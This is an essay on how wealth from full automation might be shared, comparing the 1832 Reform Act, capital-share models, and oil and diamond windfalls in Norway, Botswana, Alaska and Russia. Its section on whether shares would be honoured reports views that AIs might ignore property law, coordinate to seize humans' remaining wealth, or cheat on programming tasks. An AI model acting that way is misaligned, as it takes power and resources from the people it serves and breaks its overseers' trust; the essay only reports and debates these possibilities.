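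Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, in which elites share power to head off a revolution, fits 1832 in some ways. *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (Aidt and Franck, 2015) tests the theory using the Swing riots. Most of the riots fell between the general election of summer 1830 and that of spring 1831, which was in effect a referendum on reform. Aidt and Franck mapped 2,818 riots and counted how many occurred within ten kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies. They checked whether constituencies with more riots nearby swung further towards the Whigs and Radicals, who supported reform.

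The average share of seats that pro-reform parties won in a constituency rose from 43 to 57 percent, and in the basic estimate the riots account for about half of the rise. Riots might have broken out in places that were turning towards reform anyway, but they don't predict how a place voted in 1830, before most of them happened. The unrest also spread along the roads from Sevenoaks in Kent, so Aidt and Franck could use travel time from Sevenoaks to isolate differences in rioting that had little to do with local politics. This gave an effect large enough to explain the whole rise.

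Riots may have mattered less inside Parliament. Aidt and Franck (2019), in *What motivates an oligarchic elite to democratize?*, studied the Commons vote of March 1831, which the reformers won by 302 to 301. Violent unrest in towns had some influence on how members voted, but rural unrest did not. Peaceful campaigning and mass support also mattered, and some members backed reform because their counties stood to gain seats. So fear was probably one cause among several, and it influenced voters who had seen the riots more than politicians in London.

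The reform did not give the rioters themselves the vote. The Act extended it to town householders whose property was worth at least £10 a year and to better-off tenants in the countryside. Farm labourers had to wait until 1884. Aidt and Franck suggest that voters hoped a limited reform would keep radical leaders and the poor from joining forces. If so, an elite under threat may need to share power only with the groups that could organise a revolt.

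Lizzeri and Persico (2004), in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?*, offer a rival explanation in which many existing voters gained from extending the vote. In a hypothetical town of 1,000 residents, 100 can vote and the budget is 100. Forty of the voters are undecided, so politicians compete for them with jobs and favours worth 2.5 each. The same money would buy drains worth 1.5 to every resident. The other 60 voters would much rather have drains, but no politician offers drains because the undecided voters prefer favours. If everyone could vote and 400 people were undecided, favours would be worth only 0.25 to each of them, so politicians would promise drains. Sixty of the original 100 voters would be better off, and so would have voted for the change.

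British cities needed drains in the 1830s, when life expectancy in large provincial cities was 29 and cholera spread from poor districts to rich ones. Local government's share of public spending rose from 17 percent in 1790 to 41 percent in 1890, and much of the increase went on sewers, clean water and paved roads. Spending on poor relief fell after 1832, which is hard to explain if the elite was trying to prevent a revolution by giving money to the poor. Lizzeri and Persico don't deny that there was a threat of revolution, and they accept that it may have contributed alongside the motive they describe.

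Basu and colleagues think this account reverses cause and effect. They used 300 parliamentary votes between 1830 and 1918 to estimate what share of men each member of Parliament wanted to have the vote. Liberals wanted a far larger share than Conservatives did. In both parties, members from constituencies with very unequal earnings wanted a share 10 to 20 percentage points lower than members from very equal ones did, apparently because poor voters there would want higher taxes on the rich. Basu and colleagues conclude that falling inequality made reform easier, and that the First World War won over many of the remaining Conservatives.

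These explanations have different implications for AI. If Lizzeri and Persico are right, owners might share power after full automation for reasons unrelated to anyone's labour, which would support the case for reforming later. But owners would have to keep depending on the same public services as everyone else, and sharing power brought Victorian cities better services, not more income for the poor. If Basu and colleagues are right, elites share power most willingly when inequality is low. Full automation could push inequality far above anything on record, so it would be much better to settle political rights beforehand.

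### The long wait for a welfare state

Parliament restricted children's hours in textile mills in 1833 and women's in 1847, when few mill workers could vote. People who trust the conscience of elites, or the rivalries among them, to protect workers can reasonably cite these laws. But the laws cost the state very little, and they protected people whom the mills still needed.

The vote didn't bring quick transfers either. In the 1870s, soon after the second Reform Act, local officials made a concerted effort to stop giving relief outside workhouses, and the number of people receiving it fell by a third in five years. Lizzeri and Persico note that the wider franchise didn't extend to the local bodies that controlled welfare, which may be one reason. Workers gained more in the labour market. After 1867, Parliament recognised trade unions and legalised strikes, which probably raised wages.

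Transfers grew from the 1890s. Between 1906 and 1911 a Liberal government introduced free meals for needy schoolchildren, pensions for poor people over 70, and national insurance against sickness and unemployment. The first pensioners were born in the 1830s, around the time Parliament cut poor relief.

Britain eventually shared its industrial gains widely without a revolution, although it had been unequal and few people could vote. This counts against the strict claim that gains can be shared only if reforms come first. But almost everything that helped British workers after 1840 depended on employers or the state needing them. Employers had to pay more because labour was scarce, strikes hurt employers because the strikers' work was valuable, and it became harder to refuse men the vote during a war in which the state needed millions of them as soldiers. Full automation would remove that need.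 Better drains were the main improvement that didn't depend on it, because the rich wanted them for their own health.

A single country's history can't show which of these causes mattered most, because they overlapped. Emigration and cheap American grain also helped raise wages after 1870, though Allen thinks they were secondary. Another country with the same machines but different politics might have shared the gains sooner or not at all.

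Britain also had far more time than an AI transition might allow. Crafts calculates that output per worker grew by only about 0.3 percent a year between 1800 and 1830, with steam power contributing almost nothing. Political movements could therefore fail and try again. The Chartists, who demanded the vote for all men, collapsed in 1848, but Britain still needed its workers when Parliament extended the vote in 1867, 1884 and 1918. A movement that failed shortly before full automation might not get another chance.

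## Asset ownership at the time of the transition

British wages caught up after 1840 because factory owners kept adding machines that needed workers to run them. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel argue that this correction would stop once machines could run without people. Almost everything would then eventually belong to whoever was richest at the time of the transition, or to their heirs, unless governments taxed capital heavily.

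The essay responds to the economist Thomas Piketty, who argued in 2013 that inequality tends to keep growing because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past but is probably right about the future.

### When extra machines stop raising wages

As long as machines need workers to operate them, each extra machine earns less than the one before because there are fewer workers per machine. Wages rise because each worker has more equipment. Rich people who save a lot therefore push down the return on everyone's savings, including their own.

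The size of this effect depends on the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is 2, firms use about 2 percent more machines per worker when the cost of machines falls 1 percent relative to wages.

Suppose that owners receive a third of all income, half as much as workers, and that the number of machines per worker then quadruples. If the elasticity is 0.5, the rent on a machine must fall to a sixteenth of its old level, relative to wages, before firms will use all the machines. Four times as many machines at a sixteenth of the rent bring in a quarter as much, so owners now receive an eighth of what workers do, or 11 percent of all income. If the elasticity is 2, the relative rent only halves, so owners' income doubles relative to wages and they receive half of all income.

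| Elasticity of substitution | Capital share with 4 times the machines per worker | Capital share with 100 times |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 50% | 83% |
| Unlimited | 67% | 98% |

Most evidence puts the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour below 1 so far. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour in the United States. They also point out that inventors mostly try to save labour, which would make little sense if labour weren't the scarce input. Robots that could do any job would change this, because they would stay useful however few workers there were.

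One way to see the change coming would be to measure the share of a product's price that ultimately goes to owners, including the owners of its suppliers. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* tracks this share for specific industries. In a June 2026 interview with Patel, Trammell said it had stayed at around 50 percent for American computers and electronics. So even in that industry, about half of what customers pay still goes to workers along the supply chain.

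### Who would start ahead

If all Americans held the same mix of assets, then as capital's share of income approached 100 percent, the Gini coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75, the same as for wealth. But company shares, which are owned far more unequally than other assets, will probably gain more from automation. According to Trammell and Patel, the richest 1 percent of Americans own 54 percent of publicly traded shares and the poorer half own 1 percent. In 2022, 42 percent of Americans owned no shares. About a quarter have no wealth or owe more than they own.

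The poorer half hold about half of their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes. Trammell and Patel think a cheap house is almost the worst asset to hold, because it doesn't help produce chips, robots or energy. Most of its value comes from the building and from being near other people. The price of the median American house, $411,000, would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

Rising share prices have already widened the wealth gap in the United States. According to Bloomberg Government's *Rich Americans Had a Good 2025, While Everyone Else Fell Behind* (2026), the top 1 percent of households held 31.7 percent of the country's wealth in the third quarter of 2025, nearly as much as the bottom 90 percent. Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026) reported that shares made up a record 33 percent of household wealth at the end of 2025.

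Ordinary savers also have little access to companies not listed on a stock exchange. Private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent in 2025. Trammell and Patel attribute this to the growing importance of secret technology, which small investors can't assess and large ones can pay experts to examine. Trammell seemed less worried by June 2026. He told Patel that the leading AI companies would probably go public soon, and that AI might lower the cost of meeting the disclosure rules that discourage firms from listing.

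### From nine to one to thirty-one to one

Rudolf Laine had earlier argued that AI would freeze the distribution of wealth. As Scott Alexander summarises the argument in his Astral Codex Ten post *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World...*, everyone would have roughly equally good AI investment advisers, so everyone's wealth would grow at the same rate. Trammell and Patel expect the gaps to widen instead. The rich would probably go on saving more, and they could still buy investments closed to small savers. Piketty found that between 1980 and 2010 the largest American university endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones.

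A small difference in returns has large effects over time. Suppose one family owns $900,000 and another owns $100,000. The first earns 25 percent a year, the second earns 20 percent, and both reinvest everything. After 30 years the first family has about $727 million and the second about $24 million. The ratio of their wealth has grown from 9 to 1 to about 31 to 1, although the poorer family is about 237 times richer than it was. A third family that started with nothing and could find no paid work would still have nothing.

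Great fortunes have rarely grown like this for long. Heirs squandered them, foundations spent them, and many investors missed the few companies that produced most of the growth. Patel notes that before index funds, which buy shares in every large listed company, families found it hard even to keep pace with the economy. Better investment advice, longer lives, and trusts that limit what heirs can spend would all help fortunes last.

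This arithmetic alone does not make early reform urgent. To make the two families equal, a government would have to move 44 percent of the richer family's wealth to the poorer one at the start, or 48 percent after 30 years. Restoring the poorer family's original tenth of their combined wealth by then would take only 7 percent. A government that can still tax the rich therefore loses little by waiting, apart from whatever the poor suffer in the meantime. Individuals face a much stricter deadline, because people without assets mostly acquire them by saving from wages, which they can't do once wages end. The case for early reform therefore depends mainly on whether governments will still be able to collect the tax later.

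### Taxing capital that can leave

Trammell and Patel want a high, progressive global tax on capital, and they expect it to become harder to collect. Owners can seldom move a factory abroad, but they can build the next one there. Suppose an investor has $1 billion in each of two countries, and one raises its tax, so she puts all new profits into the other. She would need more than eight years to have twice as much capital in the low-tax country as in the high-tax one if capital earns 5 percent a year, but well under a year if it earns 100 percent. Owners also have more chances to move when equipment ages quickly, because they must replace it more often, and the processors used for AI already lose about 30 percent of their value each year.

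Factories today also have to be where the skilled workers are. Robot factories could go almost anywhere, perhaps including international waters and outer space, where no country collects tax.

Large countries can now pressure tax havens because the havens are small. In 2010 the United States passed a law that threatened foreign banks with a 30 percent tax on payments from America, which got Switzerland to abandon its banking secrecy. But a haven that attracted self-replicating factories might outgrow the countries trying to punish it, and could threaten them militarily. Trammell and Patel hope that AI will make international agreements easier to monitor and enforce, though they call this hope tenuous. Reaching such agreements while the havens are still small would be safer.

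Yet the same essay argues that redistribution should get easier as long as democracy lasts, partly because there is less need to reward hard work. Trammell and Patel add that people see inequality from capital, especially inherited capital, as less fair than inequality from wages. Voters might therefore equalise income from capital without making it more acceptable for the state to violate other rights. Trammell and Patel particularly favour taxing large inheritances. Around half of what people leave behind is money they would have spent if they had lived longer, so taxing inheritances discourages saving less than taxing the living.

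These two claims are compatible, because one is about what voters would want and the other is about what a single country could enforce. Together they suggest that a democracy could become more willing to tax capital just as that capital was moving abroad. Taxes on land and other natural resources would avoid this problem, though Trammell and Patel doubt that these taxes could raise much more than 5 percent of national income.

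Mowshowitz is less worried about capital flight. He argues that powerful countries can impose capital controls and bully weaker ones, and that in such a rich world a very small tax would let everyone live in luxury. But he doubts that voters would still be in charge once they had neither economic nor military power. Even so, he strongly opposes wealth taxes now. In early 2026 he warned that a proposed Californian wealth tax covering unrealised gains in startups would destroy San Francisco as a technology centre. If he is right, a wealth tax in a single state could do serious damage long before full automation.

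### Would workers pay the tax?

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI could greatly raise capital's share of income but doubts that the share would reach 100 percent. That would happen only if machines replaced people perfectly in every task, or if capital accumulated indefinitely, making wages negligible beside profits.

Endless accumulation would be hard to sustain. Suppose savers want 3 percent a year in return for waiting, and AI hardware loses 30 percent of its value each year because better models replace it. The next machine must then earn 33 percent a year, however many machines already exist. If the return drops below that, owners stop adding machines, and capital's share settles at perhaps 70 or 80 percent. Faster progress would make machines better at replacing workers, but it would also make existing machines obsolete sooner. As Albrecht acknowledges,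 robots that built other robots cheaply would lower the required return, but new machines would still have to earn it at every level of wealth.

Even if capital's share of income stopped at 75 percent, most income would go to whoever owned the machines. Workers would share the remaining 25 percent, down from the 60 percent or more they have usually had.

Albrecht's objection to the tax is more troubling. Suppose savers insist on earning 4 percent a year after tax and will otherwise spend their money. Without a tax, firms add machines until the last one earns 4 percent. If the government takes half the return, a machine must earn 8 percent to be worth building, so firms don't build those that would earn less. Owners still get their 4 percent, but workers have less equipment and earn lower wages. A worldwide tax doesn't solve this, because owners who can't move their savings abroad can still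 stop saving. Albrecht adds that the effect is worse when machines can easily replace workers, because firms then cut back further on machines as they become more expensive.

If savers insist on a fixed return, workers would lose more in wages than they would get back, even if the government gave them all the tax revenue. Albrecht also applies this objection to an economy where labour's share is close to zero, but it is much weaker there. People who earn no wages have none to lose, so they gain from almost any transfer, even if the tax slows growth. Mowshowitz makes a broader version of this criticism, that it is odd to ask how easily capital replaces labour in a world where it has already done so.

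Albrecht's argument mainly concerns the years before that point, which he supposes will last at least two decades. It counts against high taxes on new investment during those years, but not against all early reform. In a note they added in January 2026, Trammell and Patel accept that a flat tax on consumption, paid out equally as a basic income, would not discourage saving in a fully automated economy. But the tax wouldn't stop wealth from becoming ever more concentrated, and they favour taxing capital because they also want to spread the power that comes with owning it.

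### Would people still pay for people?

Technology analyst Ben Thompson argues in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* that there may be no problem to solve, especially before AI takes off, while the economy badly needs investment. He reasons that if machines can do everything, everyone can have everything, so it hardly matters who owns the robots. That would follow if the owners let everyone use them, but whether they would is disputed.

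Thompson also points to farming, which employed 81 percent of Americans in 1810 and 1 percent two centuries later. People moved into better-paid jobs that nobody had imagined. But machines couldn't yet do those jobs, so the precedent is a poor guide to full automation.

His better argument is that people want other people. He expects audiences and lovers to keep preferring human podcasters and human partners, and buyers to value human art more once AI art is everywhere. He also thinks Trammell and Patel are inconsistent because they assume people will still envy those who have more, but give little weight to the desire for human company, which could give everyone work.

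The economist Alex Imas makes a similar case in *What will be scarce?*. He predicts that spending will shift to a "relational sector" in which human involvement is part of what customers are buying. This could include many ordinary jobs. An AI might do a doctor's paperwork and most of the diagnosis, while patients pay extra for a person to explain the result and support them. In the June interview, Imas described an experiment in which people bid real money for an art print. They offered much more for a unique print if it was made by a person rather than an AI. When they heard that there were 500 copies, they offered far less for the human print but no less for the AI one. This suggests that people will pay extra for human involvement, but much less so when the work is mass-produced.

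In *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (Forethought, 2026), Trammell shows that even a mild preference for human work could, in principle, push labour's share of income towards 100 percent. As machines multiplied and the number of people did not, machine-made goods such as cars, clothes and food would become so abundant that people would eventually prefer one concert ticket to twice as much of everything else. Nearly all spending would then go to performers, even though nobody needs concerts to survive.

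He still expects labour's share to fall, because inventors keep finding new things for people to want. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that once people had enough horses, cheese and yurts, they would spend the rest of their money on singers, but they eventually bought cars and smartphones. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up only 1.1 percent of American spending today. Concerts and other human services also take up time that people could spend on something machines may have made far more enjoyable. Finally, some rich people would rather build more robots than go to concerts. They will save the most, so their tastes will gradually come to dominate the economy.

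None of this is certain, and in June Trammell called the effect of full automation on capital's share ambiguous. In his account, wages could rise even as labour's share shrank, much as Italians earn more by trading with the rest of the world than they would alone. Workers might then live well, with some savings and a little bargaining power, while the wealth gap between them and the owners of machines kept widening. But if most of the demand for human work were for a few star performers, everyone else would be in much the same position as under full automation.

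Jones and Tonetti give a different reason to expect a slower change. In their model of automation, tasks depend on one another, so the few that people still do hold back the whole economy even after machines do most of the others. Labour would keep much of its value until very late in the process, which would give governments more time, but it could then lose that value suddenly.

### Would anyone honour the shares?

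A share is worth something only while someone enforces the owner's claim to it. Thompson finds it odd to imagine an AI that can do everything yet obeys people and the property laws of 2025. Mowshowitz quotes several writers who think this assumption is absurd. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, compares relying on it to waving an ownership claim written in crayon at the sea. Oliver Habryka adds that property rights have not historically survived changes this large.

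The shares could also lose their importance without anyone stealing them. Mowshowitz expects that AIs allowed to own property would invest better than any human and end up with nearly all the capital. The AIs would be like the family earning 25 percent a year, and all humans would be like the poorer family. He also thinks the AIs might eventually coordinate to take what humans had left while still respecting each other's property, as groups have often done to rich minorities that had lost power.

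Alexander agrees that nobody would get anything if AI turned against people, but he argues that property surviving is one of many possibilities. AI companies already write specifications for how their models should behave and train the models to follow them. He expects these to keep containing roughly the instructions an employer would give a good remote worker: serve customers well, obey the law, and defer to a corporate board, which might later include government officials. A chief executive who wanted the AI to obey him alone would have to say so in a public document or persuade his staff to train it in secret. If superintelligence followed soon after AI that worked like a good employee, there would be little time to replace the existing system, and money might keep its value.

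Critics reply that models already break their specifications, for instance by cheating on programming tasks, and that a determined executive could fill the key jobs with loyalists. Alexander doubts that an executive could do this, because members of past safety teams at OpenAI publicly criticised its chief executive, quit and founded competitors. This is some evidence that staff would resist a plot, but it hardly bears on whether a superintelligence would follow its specification.

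In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander says people shouldn't worry much about missing out. He calls capture by oligarchs a "tiny shoreline" between annihilation and plenty for all. Even if oligarchs did take control, he jokes, the worst case would be owning a moon in one of Dario Amodei's galaxies, because Amodei has pledged to give away 10 percent of his wealth. That 10 percent would be more than enough for people to live on, but Amodei alone would control the rest.

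If Alexander is right about how AI will treat the law, the order of reform matters less than Trammell and Patel suggest. An AI that upheld existing shareholdings because the law required it would presumably also uphold a later law that divided them up. Citizens could then wait to pass reforms, provided they still controlled the legislature and nobody had changed whose orders the AI followed.

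## Oil, diamonds and privatised state firms

Oil and diamonds can bring a government a large income that depends little on most people's work. Places that found them are therefore the nearest precedent for sharing the profits of full automation. Norway, Botswana and Alaska are the usual success stories. In all three, the public owned the resource before much money came in, and politicians worked out later how to save or distribute the money. Russia, by contrast, handed out its state firms in the 1990s before it had courts and regulators that could protect small shareholders.

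### Norway spent the money first

Norway was a stable democracy with an honest civil service long before it found oil. According to Norges Bank Investment Management's *The history*, its government claimed the continental shelf in the 1960s, before drilling began, and licensed foreign companies to explore it. They found the giant Ekofisk field in 1969, and production began in 1971. That June, a parliamentary committee set out ten principles with cross-party support, including national control of all operations and a state oil company. Gjerde's *The 10 oil commandments* reproduces them. Parliament created the state company, Statoil, and a separate petroleum directorate a year later.

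None of the ten principles mentioned saving. A government report in 1974 discussed how to spend the revenue on a better society straight away. In 1983 a committee chaired by Hermod Skånland of the central bank suggested a fund, but he doubted that politicians would leave hundreds of billions of kroner abroad while voters had unmet needs at home. He thought it safer to pump the oil slowly. In 1990 parliament passed a law to establish the fund, and the first deposit followed in 1996. Jan Qvigstad, the central bank's deputy governor, said in a lecture printed in Norges Bank's *On managing wealth* (2012) that Norway had spent all its oil revenue for the first 25 years.

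Norway's government saves its oil revenue in a fund and spends only what the fund earns, under a rule that dates from 2001 and has since been revised. The fund held 19.7 trillion kroner at the end of 2024.

*Tales and theories as levers of expert influence* (Øvald, Tranøy and Raknes, 2024), which draws on interviews with 26 politicians and officials, gives much of the credit for Norway's oil fund to government economists, who presented it as a way to protect wealth for future generations. In Qvigstad's less flattering account, revenue eventually rose so fast that the government had some left over.

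Norway's experience is good evidence that a country can decide how to use a windfall long after it starts. But by 1990 the Norwegian state already received the money, so the government only had to persuade parliament to save it and didn't have to take anything from private owners.

### Botswana's diamonds

When Botswana became independent in 1966, it had 12 kilometres of paved road and 22 university graduates. In 1967 a new law moved mineral rights from the tribes to the national government. Geologists from the mining company De Beers found the Orapa diamond deposit that year, and the mine opened in 1972. The main mines were on the land of the Bangwato, President Seretse Khama's tribe, so his own people gave up the most.

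*An African Success Story* (Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, 2001) reports that Khama and De Beers likely knew before independence that there were diamonds and roughly where they were. The law is sometimes described as a rule made before anyone knew who would gain from it, which is therefore probably too simple. But it did come well before the diamond revenue, and before most other people could have known what their tribe was losing.

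Income per head in Botswana grew by 7.7 percent a year between 1965 and 1998, the fastest rate in the world. The government invested heavily in roads, schools and health care, and it has amended its mining law only twice in more than 50 years, according to *Mineral Resource Governance in Botswana* (Ndlovu and Vandome, 2024). But the gains were shared very unequally, with a Gini coefficient of 0.56 in the mid-1980s and 0.54 in the mid-1990s, about as high as in South Africa. Unemployment was also very high, and there is evidence that the government treated the San minority ruthlessly.

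Acemoglu and colleagues suggest several reasons for Botswana's good government, but call their explanation a conjecture because they can't test it statistically. Before colonial rule, ordinary men could criticise their chiefs in public assemblies. Britain mostly neglected the territory and left those institutions alone. The new country's leaders owned cattle, so they wanted secure property rights, and some of them were unusually far-sighted. According to a post on an LSE blog, the evidence on colonial rule is mixed, since the British fixed tribal boundaries and promoted some chiefs over others.

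The World Bank also credits Botswana's luck in having a fairly homogeneous population. But probably no more than half of the people descend from the Tswana tribes, which had long absorbed outsiders, so the country's unity may be partly a result of its institutions.

Elections seem to have helped too, even though one party won all of them until October 2024. After a setback in the 1969 election, the ruling party launched a large programme of rural investment before the next one. It needed the support of rural voters, most of whom weren't needed to run the diamond mines. This is modest evidence that people can use their votes to win a share of income they do little to produce.

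### Alaska's dividend

In 1969 Alaska auctioned drilling rights on state land for $900 million, when its yearly budget was about $100 million, according to KTOO's *Alaska, Inc*. The state spent all of the money on construction and social programmes, including student loans and payments to older residents, before any oil entered the new pipeline in 1977.

This annoyed Alaskans enough that they changed the rules. In a 1975 letter quoted by Commonwealth North (2026), state legislator Terry Gardiner wrote that Alaskans everywhere were asking, "What happened to the $900 million from Prudhoe Bay?" In 1976 voters approved, by 75,588 to 38,518, a constitutional amendment that put at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties and lease payments into a Permanent Fund. The amendment left out oil taxes, which only one state senator had voted to include, according to Cole in *The Permanent Fund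 at 50*. The legislature approved a yearly dividend for residents in 1980, and the first cheque, for $1,000, went out in 1982.

Alaska could learn from its mistake because most of the oil was still in the ground. If ownership of the machines were settled in the first few years of full automation, a government that wasted those years might have no comparable wealth left to save.

The dividend has been less secure than the fund. Under Alaska's constitution, the state may use the fund's principal only for investments, but the legislature can decide how to use the income. When oil prices fell and the state faced a $3.5 billion deficit, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for the 2016 dividend, cutting each payment from over $2,000 to $1,022. The state's supreme court ruled in 2017 that the dividend had to compete for funding every year like any other programme.

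Legislators then began using the fund's earnings to pay for government. The fund reached $89.3 billion in April 2026 and now provides more than half of the state's unrestricted revenue, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *A Legacy of Stewardship for Generations*. The 2025 dividend was $1,000, the same as in 1982, although prices had more than tripled.

Alaska has had no state income tax since 1980, so the main alternative to smaller dividends was to tax people again. If each member of a family of four loses $1,000, the family loses a tenth of its income if it earns $40,000, but only a hundredth if it earns $400,000. Voters with high incomes therefore had good reason to prefer smaller dividends. Qvigstad thought that sending everyone a cheque would give them a strong incentive to protect the fund. It seems to have done so, but it did much less to protect the dividend itself.

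Alaska's experience somewhat strengthens the case for Drago and Laine's proposal to put basic needs in a constitution, because the state kept to its constitutional rule but not to the ordinary law. Both had the protection of voters and courts, though, so Alaska's experience doesn't show how either would fare without them.

### Do good institutions have to come first?

In economics, the resource curse is the tendency of countries rich in natural resources to grow slowly. Mehlum, Moene and Torvik argue in *Institutions and the Resource Curse* (2006) that this happens only where institutions make grabbing wealth more rewarding than producing it. In their model, each entrepreneur chooses between running a business and chasing resource money, for instance through corruption. If the courts are weak, a new oilfield gives entrepreneurs a reason to give up their businesses. The country can then lose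 more business income than it gains from the oil, because businesses depend on each other for customers.

The model also implies that larger windfalls need better institutions. Suppose ordinary profits come to 90 and resource income to 10. Everyone will keep producing as long as a producer gets at least a tenth as much of the resource income as a grabber would. If the two figures are swapped, a producer must get at least nine-tenths as much. A country that handled oil well might therefore mishandle a much larger windfall from AI.

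To test the theory, Mehlum and colleagues compared growth in income per head in 87 countries from 1965 to 1990. They measured resource wealth by raw-material exports as a share of national income in 1970. They scored institutions from 0 to 1 by averaging ratings for the rule of law, corruption, the bureaucracy, and the risks that the government would seize property or break contracts. They held other factors such as investment and initial income fixed, and estimated the effect of resources on growth as −14.34 + 15.40 × the institutional score. The table applies this formula to a country whose raw-material exports are larger by 10 percent of national income.

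| Country | Institutional score | Estimated change in yearly growth, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 0.31 | −0.96 |
| Venezuela | 0.56 | −0.57 |
| Botswana | 0.70 | −0.36 |
| Norway | 0.96 | +0.04 |

The resource curse disappears above an institutional quality score of 0.93, which 15 of the countries reached. Even for those countries, the estimated benefit of having resources is tiny, so good institutions seem to have prevented harm more than they turned resources into faster growth.

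Botswana fits the estimate poorly, since it grew quickly despite a score well below the threshold. But it hardly counts as resource-rich in the data, which put its raw-material exports at 5 percent of national income in 1970, two years before the Orapa diamond mine opened.

More seriously, the study doesn't clearly measure institutions before the windfall. An alternative version of the test uses a rule-of-law score from 1982, long after growth had begun to make some countries richer and perhaps better governed. Mehlum and colleagues cite other studies that tried to rule out this effect of growth on institutions and mostly supported their finding. In *Cursed by Resources or Institutions?* (2006), they also discuss whether resource money makes bad institutions worse, which would give those countries a double curse. A country can also grow quickly without sharing the gains, as Botswana did.

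Political scientists also disagree about whether oil keeps dictators in power. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) objected to comparing oil states with other countries, because the two groups differ in many ways that have nothing to do with oil. They instead tracked individual countries over long periods to see whether each became less democratic as it relied more on resources. Generally it didn't, and some of their estimates linked greater reliance to more democracy. Critics reply that foreign companies used to take much of the oil income, so older data are weak evidence of what happens when governments keep it.

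A later analysis of 166 countries between 1816 and 2006 may explain part of the disagreement. It found that dependence on resources made autocracies less likely to become democratic but had no appreciable effect on whether democracies survived. That is encouraging for Trammell and Patel's argument for redistributing later, which depends on democracy lasting. People who live in an autocracy when the windfall arrives have the strongest reason to want political reform first, because the windfall could make their country less likely to become democratic.

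### Russia gave away the firms before it had the courts

From 1992 the Russian government gave every citizen, including children, a voucher to exchange for shares in state firms. This was universal basic capital, and it resembled Alder's plan more closely than anything in Norway or Alaska.

Russia's voucher programme didn't spread ownership equally. Managers and workers could buy a majority of their own firm on favourable terms, and managers usually ended up in charge. Many other people sold their vouchers cheaply or put them into investment funds that failed or vanished. Those who kept their shares could do little if a manager sold the firm's output at a low price to a company he owned. Russia passed its main laws on companies and securities only after the programme had ended.

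The loans-for-shares sales of 1995 were worse. The Russian government was short of money and faced an election the next year. It borrowed from a few banks, offering its stakes in some of the best oil and metals companies as security. When it didn't repay, the banks sold the stakes, generally to their own associates. Banks also ran the auctions that decided who would make the loans. Oneximbank, which ran the one for 38 percent of Norilsk Nickel, rejected an offer of $355 million and accepted one of $170 million from its own side.

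According to official figures, Russia's Gini coefficient for income rose from 0.26 in 1991 to about 0.41 in 1994, before these sales took place. High inflation and lost jobs also contributed, so privatisation can't explain the whole rise.

### Why the winners didn't want better rules

*After the Big Bang* (Hoff and Stiglitz, 2004) explains why private owners might not demand good courts to protect their new property, although reformers had hoped they would.

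Suppose the new owner of a factory can either run it well or strip it, which means selling the equipment and moving the money abroad. In this invented example, running it well earns 100 if the country gets honest courts and 20 if it doesn't. Stripping it earns 50 with honest courts, which recover some of the money, and 60 without them. The owner will strip the factory if he thinks the chance of honest courts is below about 44 percent. Once he has stripped it, he will oppose honest courts because he keeps more money without them.

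In *The Transition from Communism* (2004), Hoff and Stiglitz argue that people's economic actions and political positions depend on each other. If most owners of privatised firms expect the courts to stay bad, they all strip their firms' assets and nobody influential asks for better courts, so the courts stay bad. Every owner would be richer if they all built up their firms and supported the rule of law.

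Hellman (1998) argues in *Winners Take All* that the early winners from reform did more to stop it halfway than the people who had lost their jobs or savings. Many scholars had thought a backlash from those losers was the main danger, because they expected reform to make life worse before it got better. Suppose a trader with an export licence can buy oil at a controlled price of $10 a barrel and sell it abroad for $100. He gained from the reform that let him export, but he would lose his $90 profit if the government freed the domestic price. He therefore supports the export reform and lobbies hard against freeing the price.

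Hellman found that governments facing more political competition went further with reform, which suggests that voters were less of an obstacle than reformers had feared. The IMF (2000) described many of the partly reformed countries as "stuck in a rut", rather than moving more slowly than the countries ahead of them.

Distributing shares in AI companies early, as some propose, could likewise create a group of owners who profit from weak rules and have the money to keep them weak. But the winners of Russia's privatisation were not fully secure. In 2003 the police arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, whose bank had acquired the oil company Yukos through the loans-for-shares scheme. Russia had never built independent courts that could have protected him, and the state soon took over most of Yukos's assets.

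Andrei Shleifer, an economist who had advised the Russian government on privatisation, and the political scientist Daniel Treisman defended the reforms in *A Normal Country*. They argued that Russia was about as corrupt and unequal as other middle-income countries. They also argued that official figures exaggerated its economic collapse, because Soviet factories had made many things nobody wanted and private firms later hid output from the tax authorities. They pointed out that some of the companies sold through loans for shares did very well under their new owners, and that the state had not managed them honestly before the sale.

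Those are reasonable points about output, and they make it harder to blame Russia's troubles on privatisation alone. But they are a much weaker defence of how Russia shared the gains, since a well-run oil company can still make only a few people rich.

Poland is a useful comparison because its reforms were as bold as Russia's in some respects. It freed most prices in January 1990, two years before Russia, but took longer to privatise its large state firms. It reopened its stock exchange in 1991 with a securities regulator already in place, and waited until the mid-1990s to offer every adult a cheap stake in funds that held shares in about 500 companies. By 1996 Poland's output had passed its 1989 level, while Russia's was still falling. Inequality also rose less in Poland than in Russia.

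Poland had other advantages. It had spent fewer decades under communism, most of its farms were already private, and it hoped to join the European Union, which required legal reforms. It also had less oil and metal to steal. Still, the comparison gives some reason to build regulators before handing out assets, even if that means a delay.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Drago and Laine's "intelligence curse" draws on the experience of oil states, but the benefits of AI are harder to share than those of oil. Norway taxes oil companies' profits at 78 percent, and companies keep drilling there because oilfields can't move. An AI company that expects a heavy tax can build its next data centre in another country, or not build it at all.

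AI companies also have private owners already, so a government that wanted an AI fund on the Norwegian or Alaskan model would first have to buy a stake, take one or tax the companies. If it waited two decades, as Norway did, the owners might be harder to confront.

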